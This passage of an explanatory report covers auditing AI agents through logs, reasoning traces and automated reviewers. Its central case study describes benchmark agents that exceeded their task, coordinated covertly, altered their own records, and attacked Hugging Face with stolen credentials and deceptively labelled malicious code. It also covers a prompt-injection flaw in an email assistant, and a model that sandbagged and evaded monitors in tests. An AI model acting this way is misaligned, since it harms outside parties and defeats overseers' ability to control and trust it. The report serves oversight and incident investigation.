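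Outside auditors usually have no such conversations, because companies generally can't share them, as OpenAI acknowledges. The group therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. With an error of that size, an auditor could detect that a behaviour had become ten times as common, but not that it had doubled.

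### What aggregate analysis hides from a reviewer

A company can also study live conversations without letting its analysts read them. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, another model writes a description of each group, and the software discards groups that are too small to protect the people in them. Analysts see only the descriptions and counts. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, works broadly this way.

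This kind of analysis can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for, but it can hide the explanation of a single case. Suppose the shop's agent handled 500 damage claims in June. Twelve came from customers with a memory entry like B's, "customer disputes charges often". The agent escalated 6 of those twelve claims and 49 (10 per cent) of the other 488. The report would show an escalation rate of 11 per cent for the group "refunds for damaged orders", which looks normal. If the software protects privacy by discarding groups of fewer than 25 people, the twelve customers can never appear as a separate group, so the report will omit the pattern that might explain B's complaint.

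A lower threshold might not help, because the software can only group conversations by what is in their summaries. B never typed the memory entry, so a summary of the messages alone will not include it. The shop could have the model summarise memory entries too, but they may be more sensitive than the messages.

Aggregate figures are still useful once a reviewer suspects a cause. If the nightly merge produced B's misleading entry, the shop can count how many entries the merge wrote using the same prompt and check whether escalations rose after that prompt came into use, without anyone reading a customer's messages.

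A reviewer has to open B's record to find out what happened, and can ask for B's permission when B complains, much as Claude users can submit a conversation as feedback. But B is complaining about being treated differently from A, who has not complained or agreed to anything. Unless the shop has another legal basis for opening A's record, the reviewer may have to compare the two cases using digests of the separate parts of their contexts, without reading what the shop stored about A.

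## Reconstructing incidents from logs

A reviewer handling customer B's complaint knows which interaction to open. After a larger incident, investigators may first have to work out which agents took part. The records may also be spread across several organisations that don't yet know they are dealing with the same event.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields. It treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which it sorts into three types. System factors, such as the training data, the system prompt and the code around the model, stay the same from one use of an agent to the next. Contextual factors are specific to the task and include its tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood,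 decided or acted, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

In the refund case, the merge prompt that produced the note "customer disputes charges often" is a system factor, and the note is a contextual factor. Treating the note as relevant to a damaged parcel would be a cognitive error.

To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. A full record of B's decision would contain most of this. Investigators may also need the model's reasoning trace, an account of how the agent got access to each tool, and the state of the tool before and after. After a serious incident, they may need supervised access to the model to rerun it.

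Ezell and his co-authors suggest that an incident report could contain a redacted log, while the developer keeps the full one for a default period and extends that period if an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the start where an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to explain a failure without detailed logs. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe the flaw but not the model's inputs and reasoning. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. The first fault might require clearer labels on outside text, and the second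 a change in training. Public incident databases rarely help with such questions because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Investigators had far more evidence after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents also reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

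The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

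Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the flaw specified in the task. The agents on the board looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and that search led to the attack.

### Checking whether the record was complete

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then another 200. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack worked, but they are a poor basis for counting and may omit agents that took part in ways the search terms didn't cover.

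To measure the gap, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to agents in the roughly 285 transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack. It traced a quarter of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent. By then the investigators had submitted two versions of their report, both based on transcripts that left out most of the activity.

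For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents used to start their messages. With the earlier set, the total was about 1,300. The rule makes clear that the set could miss agents that never touched the main board.

The investigators also had a copy of the board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The reassembled entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

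Wijk and colleagues then repeated the tracing test on 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and another six to a particular agent. From this, they conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity. The Wilson interval for 99 in 100 runs from 94.6 to 99.8 per cent, so this sample alone supports a figure around or above 95 per cent, but "well over" is slightly too confident.

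Tracing also helped establish which agent was behind a name. Any agent could post under any name, and at least one accidentally posted as another. The investigators became confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent only after they could match messages to transcripts.

An agent's transcript may not include everything it did. Three of the sampled messages were sent between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the sending agent's transcript ended. Two others came from a stretch that was lost when the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, was reset. The reset also returned the agent to an earlier state, and its later reasoning mentioned messages it did not remember sending. The messages survived because they were stored outside the container. Allowing for such gaps, the investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity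 on the board. A separate calculation put the loss from resets alone at 3 to 4 per cent.

Even 100 successes out of 100 in the tracing test would not rule out deleted messages, because the test samples only messages that still existed when OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no case in which one succeeded. However, agents had gained administrator rights over a cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, and the investigators had no transcripts from that day.

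They also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They searched for moments when a transcript happened to show the real time, such as the reply to a date command, and spaced the steps in between evenly. For example, if step 100 happened at 12:00 and step 200 at 13:00, they would estimate that step 150 happened at 12:30. But if step 120 was a 50-minute download, step 150 really happened at about 12:55.

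A 25-minute error hardly affects a daily count, but it can reverse the order in which two agents appear to have made the same discovery. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions so the investigators could test their time estimates, which were mostly accurate. One event still appeared to have happened before the message board existed, which the investigators think is a mistake.

### What altered records can hide

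About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that the agents had altered in small tests.

All the alterations the investigators found were easy to spot, as would be expected whether or not subtler ones existed. Suppose agents had altered 96 transcripts clumsily and another 50 without leaving a trace. The investigators would have found 96, just as they would have if the other 50 had been left alone. The count is also only a minimum for the clumsy alterations, because the search is known to have missed at least one. An earlier search for deception, on a smaller set of transcripts, had not detected the alterations at all.

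The investigators argue that undetected alteration on a large scale is unlikely because they would expect to have seen attempts that went further than a small test but still left traces. The agents also reported their progress to one another, and the investigators saw no message claiming such success, although they did not search thoroughly. The argument is reasonable for the period up to 13 July but weaker for the following week, when agents gained access to more of OpenAI's systems.

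To catch a log entry that was false from the start, an investigator needs another record from a place the agents could not reach, such as the servers that received their requests. A hash chain would not have solved the problem, because it would have preserved the false entry too.

### Why most agents joined and one declined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. At least one agent declined. In its reasoning, it described another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious activity that it should avoid.

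The transcripts establish what these agents received, what they wrote and what they then did. Many of the agents that joined wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, much the same objection as the one raised by the agent that declined. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A failure to notice anything wrong therefore does not explain why these agents took part.

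Other agents continued but set limits. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using credentials it should not have had. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, put the question to the board, and dropped the idea after a third agent objected. A reviewer who recorded only whether each agent joined would miss these differences.

The investigators used a model to look for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

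| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the benchmark's scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

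The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. Even if every label is right, the table covers only the reasons that appeared in the text, and it has no comparable figures for agents that stayed out. If 97 per cent of those agents were also interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain who joined.

The cause of the one refusal is unknown. The agents had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages, which may have contributed, and chance may also have played a part. If every agent had the same 93 per cent chance of joining, about 37 of the 533 would have stayed out, and some of their reasoning traces would probably have contained a sensible objection.

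An investigator could test this by restoring the context of the agent that declined to the point just before it wrote its objection, then rerunning it 100 times. If the agent joined in about 93 runs, the original refusal was mostly chance. If it declined in 80, something in its context made the difference, and matched comparisons could help identify it.

The investigators couldn't run this test on the internal model, which was behind most of the attack, because they had no way to query it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't query it either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it removed the best way to find out why the agents behaved as they did. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but results from a different model would be weak evidence about the internal one. Since encryption can be reversed, OpenAI may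 still be able to allow the experiment under tight controls.

### Errors by the models that read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The work used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings.

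The investigators caught several errors, some only after a long time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third mistake concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analysis agent, running on the same model, to review the case. Instead of correcting this, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved it.

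GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying about the evidence, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model for part of the work would at least have avoided asking a model to report on other copies of itself.

These errors matter more for findings about rare behaviour. If the software misjudged 50 agents, the figure of about 700 participants would still be roughly right. But a search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned only ten results, of which the investigators accept between three and six. None of those agents alerted anyone. People can read ten results and discard the false ones, but they can't read 1,300 very long transcripts to find cases the search missed.

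Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. This left out message boards that agents had used during training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

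These terms are open to criticism because they excluded much of what Hugging Face or the public would want to know. On 27 June, within the period under review, OpenAI staff looked into an alert about the agents and let the test continue. The seven questions did not cover whether that decision was reasonable, so OpenAI was left to assess its own conduct. Ezell and colleagues had warned that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings about incidents.

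OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators sent OpenAI more than 100 excerpts from reasoning traces, and it allowed them to publish 30 word for word. They had to paraphrase others, including the reasoning of the agent that declined to join, so readers can't check those paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model.

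The investigators disclose these terms. They mark paraphrases and many of the redactions, and say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting, editing and redaction. These disclosures help, but readers still cannot tell how an earlier draft differed in emphasis.

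There is also evidence that OpenAI cooperated. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could state the limitation. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need much more time to assemble everything. Less than two weeks later, it supplied data that was narrower than the original request but nearly complete for the period. It also invited the investigators back twice and let them question nine of its researchers. The resulting evidence is much stronger about what the agents did than about what OpenAI did.

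Some of the evidence depends on OpenAI's own statements. The company said that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. It also said that no critical steps towards the attack took place between 26 June and 6 July, when it replaced the Artifactory installation and so cleared an earlier message board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the old installation's storage, so a later inquiry might be able to recover those messages.

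### The same attack in Hugging Face's records

Hugging Face had to begin its reconstruction without the agents' transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had carried out the attack. A fuller timeline, published later that month, gave a figure of about 17,600 recovered actions, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

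| | Records from OpenAI | Hugging Face's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| Who attacked | About 700 agents | One autonomous agent system |
| Apparent main motive | Learning how the benchmark's scorer worked | Stealing the benchmark's solutions |
| End of the attack | Agents lost access on 13 July | Last recovered action on 13 July, 14:14 UTC |

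The two reconstructions agree on when the attack ended, which supports both. They differ on the number of attackers because hundreds of agents sharing credentials and tools can look like one system from outside, and only the transcripts distinguish one agent from another. The 17,600 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, so Hugging Face recovered only a small part of what the agents did, mostly without the reasoning behind it.

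The difference over motive shows the limits of inferring a reason from an action. An agent that wanted solutions and one that wanted clues about the scorer might have downloaded the same dataset. Hugging Face's inference was sensible and partly right. The model that analysed the transcripts judged that about 30 per cent of the agents that joined in the busiest hour were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records, and that about 60 per cent were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

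Hugging Face's count is not a complete or fully independent check either. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* is based on the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to the extract quoted by skybrian. The agents had been running code there, so they may have been able to reach those logs, and a count of "recovered" actions does not show how many were lost. The METR and Redwood investigators relied on timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack.

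Even accounts based on OpenAI's data differ in places. On 10 July, one agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI's report mentions 14. The two figures may refer to different things. The investigators could not resolve the discrepancy because they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

Hugging Face also used AI to analyse its logs, but commercial models refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. OpenAI's investigators had a similar problem, so OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. An organisation that expects to use a model in an investigation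 should therefore check in advance that the model will process the evidence.

### Warnings that did not stop the attack

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the record without knowing that the other company's part belonged to the same incident. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

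OpenAI had received earlier warnings. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

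On 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it became unavailable. Staff investigated the next day and found that someone had taken administrator-level control. OpenAI took the installation offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

In this case, people read the logs and identified the message board on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance in early July. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff also needed a rule for when to stop a test and whom to tell, so a better log alone would not have been enough.

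A record can also go much longer without effective review. In the case of Australia's Medicare portal, notification of an access on 18 June came 84 days later, on 10 September. The dates alone don't show whether the delay arose in detecting the access, investigating it or telling those concerned. But a delay that long can allow evidence to be deleted as well as postpone the response. Under a 30-day retention period, like the default Ezell and colleagues report for Anthropic's stored inputs and outputs, a detailed log from 18 June would have expired on 18 July, 54 days before the notification.

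## How far reasoning traces and automated reviewers can be trusted

A model's reasoning trace can mislead reviewers who use it to find the reason for a decision. Having another model read the transcripts when there are too many for people to read can also mislead them.

Suppose customer B's credit refusal came with this trace: "Income covers the instalments. The account is only eight months old and the order is large. Refuse." The trace doesn't include the note about disputed charges, although that note doubled the refusal rate in the shop's matched comparison.

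Researchers call a trace faithful if it states the factors that influenced the output. An unfaithful trace can still be informative. For example, if an agent mentions a short account history before 80 per cent of refusals but only 10 per cent of approvals, the mention helps a reader predict a refusal, even if something else caused it.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they test whether its reasoning trace is faithful by introducing a known influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the answer as influenced. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then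 decided whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

The design comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25 per cent of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2 per cent of cases.

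The models in the newer study acknowledged 69.7 per cent of influential hints overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both studies and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent, so these results don't show that newer models are more faithful. To explain the rise, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit in the newer study, the judge's definition was broader, and the provider may have updated the model.

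The type of hint made a large difference.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

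The hint about a previous conversation most resembles a stored memory, and models acknowledged it least. It is only loosely comparable to B's note about a customer, because the hint concerns the model's own earlier answer.

Some of the switches were probably noise, because Young compared only one run with the hint and one without it, on hosted models whose answers can change even at temperature zero. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, gives a rough upper limit on the noise. With it, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to that option. If all of those switches were noise, about 186 of the 650 in the table's first row could be noise too, and the traces for those answers would have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Removing them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5 to about 50 per cent, which would still be the lowest after the same correction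 to the other rows.

The rates also depend on the judging method. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compared three automated methods on the same 10,276 influenced answers. A keyword search gave 74.4 per cent, keywords followed by a panel of judge models gave 82.6 per cent, and Sonnet 4 alone gave 69.7 per cent. For the professor hint, the panel method gave 97.3 per cent and Sonnet gave 53.9 per cent. The keyword step accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet judged whether the answer depended on the hint. No one labelled a sample by hand to check which method was most accurate.

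*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't make a trace unfaithful, because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a series of steps. The distinction between an incomplete account and a false one is fair, but it doesn't help B's reviewer much, since the note is missing from the trace in either case.

Traces are still better evidence than the replies that users see. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the gap shows models suppressing what they recognise internally, but it may exist only because final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a shop that saves only its agent's replies loses much of this evidence.

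### Wrong reasons in ordinary requests

Hints are artificial, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each prompt, had a model pick out an odd behaviour, and had an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits changed the behaviour.

For one prompt, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and wrote in its trace that the show "was a big hit". The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The trace contained a plausible reason, but the show's position mattered more. Karvonen and colleagues present this as an example and don't estimate how often it happens.

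Another of their results suggests that traces are informative on average. They asked a model to read a transcript and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.81 for transcripts without reasoning and 0.87 for transcripts with it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edit that changes the behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edit that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The two sets of transcripts covered different behaviours, so the traces may not account for the whole difference.

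A reviewer might instead ask the agent afterwards why it refused B. The agent would generate a new answer, which would not be a record of the original decision. Karvonen and colleagues tested such explanations from two Qwen models and found that the explanations did not help other models predict the effects of edits. After the Qwen models were trained on completed investigations, their explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

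### Why traces are more useful on long tasks

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR concludes from its experiments that reasoning traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad for work that needs planning or memory, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning.

A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. But an agent that breaks into a server over hundreds of steps has to keep track of passwords, failed attempts and plans, and much of that ends up in its trace. The traces from the attack on Hugging Face, which contained the agents' plans and doubts, are consistent with this. B's refusal was a short decision that a four-word note could have changed, so the agent had little need to write about the note.

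This argument depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported a decrease in monitorability, which is how well someone reading a model's traces can detect misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls the content of its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

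OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It saw no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. In its alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

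A drop in flags is hard to interpret when monitorability has also fallen. If a monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 per cent of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the flags alone can't rule out that the two models misbehave at the same rate.

OpenAI concludes that auditors also need methods that don't rely on traces. One alternative is to use tools that read a model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues tested three and found that none improved predictions about which edits would change a model's behaviour. One of the tools describes a model's internal state in words, but for edits that did change the behaviour, its descriptions stated the causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time.

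### When the log doesn't contain the original trace

A customer of a commercial service may never receive the trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, says that no setting returns Claude's original reasoning. Developers can receive a summary written by a different model, which Anthropic says prevents misuse. Its newer models return an empty field by default.

If the shop's agent ran on one of these models with the default setting, B's log would be blank where the reviewer expected a trace. If a developer had switched on summaries, the log would contain a summary, but the summarising model might have left out a passing reference to the note. The note's absence from a summary is therefore weaker evidence than its absence from the trace.

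The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the shop can't read but has to send back unchanged when the agent continues after using a tool. The shop can't rely on asking the agent to repeat its reasoning in the reply instead, because several models may refuse.

The shop should record whether a saved text is an original trace, a summary or a later explanation. If it has an original trace and can rerun the model, it can resample from a particular sentence onward to test whether that sentence mattered.

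### How a model reviews transcripts

If a person needs ten minutes to read a transcript, 10,000 transcripts take 1,667 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A model can read them much faster. It receives a question and a transcript, and is instructed to support its verdict with passages from the transcript.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with a broad question and narrowing it by reading examples. The shop might begin with "Did the agent treat the customer unfairly?" and end with three conditions: the refund policy allowed the request, the agent passed it to staff anyway, and nothing else in the instructions called for that. People should then check the model's labels on transcripts not used to write the conditions. The log must also contain everything the conditions refer to, including the refund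 policy.

The purpose of the review determines which errors matter most. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) therefore makes defining the purpose the first step. Many false alarms are acceptable in a search for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, because people can check them. An estimate of how often something happens has to account for both false alarms and missed cases.

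Requiring the model to quote the transcript makes its verdict easier to check. Ordinary software can confirm that each quoted passage appears in the transcript, which catches invented evidence. This check doesn't catch a passage the model misread or a relevant one it missed.

A reviewing model can also quote a real passage and still name the wrong cause. Karvonen and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 300 transcripts in which the user had stated an opinion, and asked it why the answering model had reached its verdict. Opus attributed every verdict to the user's opinion. The opinion had made no difference in half of the transcripts, so Opus did no better than chance. A reviewing model that finds "customer disputes charges often" in B's context could likewise cite that line as the cause of a decision it had not affected.

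### Cases where logs corrected misleading scores

Benchmarks usually record only whether an agent passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which the logs contained evidence that these scores were misleading. Some scores were too high because agents that were supposed to research answers on the web found the benchmark's own answers online, or because coding agents found later versions of the code that already contained the fix. Other scores were too low. A scoring fault in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent, and installing missing software packages raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent.

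An agent can also cause harm and still get a passing score. In one study of web agents, nearly 40 per cent of successful tasks involved a breach of policy.

Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, much like the shop's agent. On average, the 13 models they tested succeeded at the same task five times in a row 20.8 per cent of the time. They then found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. On the remaining 25 tasks, the average was 40.0 per cent.

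The two averages imply that the agents succeeded five times in a row on only about 1.6 per cent of the faulty tasks. Part of the increase was predictable, because the group began its search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises a score. A team at Amazon provided better evidence of the faults by independently finding 24 faulty tasks, 20 of which the group had also identified.

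The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were roughly equal. That difference would matter to a shop choosing a refund agent, but 13 tasks are a small sample on which to base the choice.

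Kirgis and colleagues also tested how well models could find the faulty tasks. They compared the models' flags with their own manual labels. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty tasks that the model flags.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

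The models missed few faults but flagged many sound tasks. Counting GPT-5's flags would have suggested that 70 per cent of the tasks were faulty, when 50 per cent were. Relying only on the flags both models shared would not have fixed this. They shared 29 flags, but GPT-5 found only 23 real faults, so at least six of the shared flags were wrong. Two reviewing models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

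### Linking each claim to the steps behind it

A reviewer often starts from one claim and wants to know what supports it. The LEDGER system (Kim, Miao and Liu, August 2026) organises an agent's log for this purpose. Software copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A model then groups these records into steps, groups the steps into phases such as inspection or validation, and adds links between them with labels such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

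A reviewer examining B's refusal could start at the decision, follow a link to the agent's assessment, and continue to the order lookup or the stored note. Each link opens the original record, so the reviewer can check whether the link is justified.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions of a coding agent. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the links led from its report back through a chart and a repaired script to the source file. In the other, it added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. In its final message, the agent reported one passing test run. The links showed that it had tested the main behaviour in an earlier run, then made a correction, which a later run covered.

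These examples show that the software can build a usable path from a claim to the original records. Kim and colleagues did not test it with users or measure how many links were right, so the examples don't show that reviewers find more errors or work faster with it. They also warn that the model's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". A "supports" link can't establish that the note caused B's refusal, and neither can a record that the note was in the context.

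### How many of a reviewer's flags are right

Suppose the shop has a model check 10,000 conversations for unjustified escalations, and 100 of them contain one. The model flags 90 per cent of those 100 and 2 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified escalation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No unjustified escalation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

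Only 90 of the 288 flags are right, or 31 per cent. If *π* is the share of conversations with a real case, *s* the share of real cases that the model finds, and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Precision falls as the problem becomes rarer. If 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations contained an unjustified escalation, the same model would produce 900 correct flags and 180 false ones, so 83 per cent of its flags would be correct. A precision figure from a test set with many problem cases therefore won't hold in live traffic where such cases are rare.

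The share of flagged conversations is 2.88 per cent, almost three times the true rate of 1 per cent. If the shop knew the model's error rates, it could correct for them:

π = (0.0288 − f) / (s − f) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

This correction is sensitive to errors in *f* when the problem is rare. If the shop wrongly believed that *f* was 1.5 per cent, it would calculate a true rate of about 1.6 per cent.

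### Correcting the estimate with human readers

Having people read some of the conversations is safer. If staff read all 288 flagged conversations, they will find the 90 real cases and can discard the rest. They still won't know how many the model missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the 9,712 unflagged conversations.

Suppose they read 1,000 of those and find one unjustified escalation. The estimated total is

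90 + 9,712 × (1 / 1,000) ≈ 100

Staff have read 1,288 conversations, which takes about 215 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000. One case in 1,000 is weak evidence, and a 95 per cent interval for the total number of cases runs from about 90 to 144. If staff read 1,288 conversations chosen at random from all 10,000 without using the model, they would expect to find about 13 cases, and the interval would be wider, from 59 to 172. The model therefore makes the estimate more precise, even though most of its flags are wrong.

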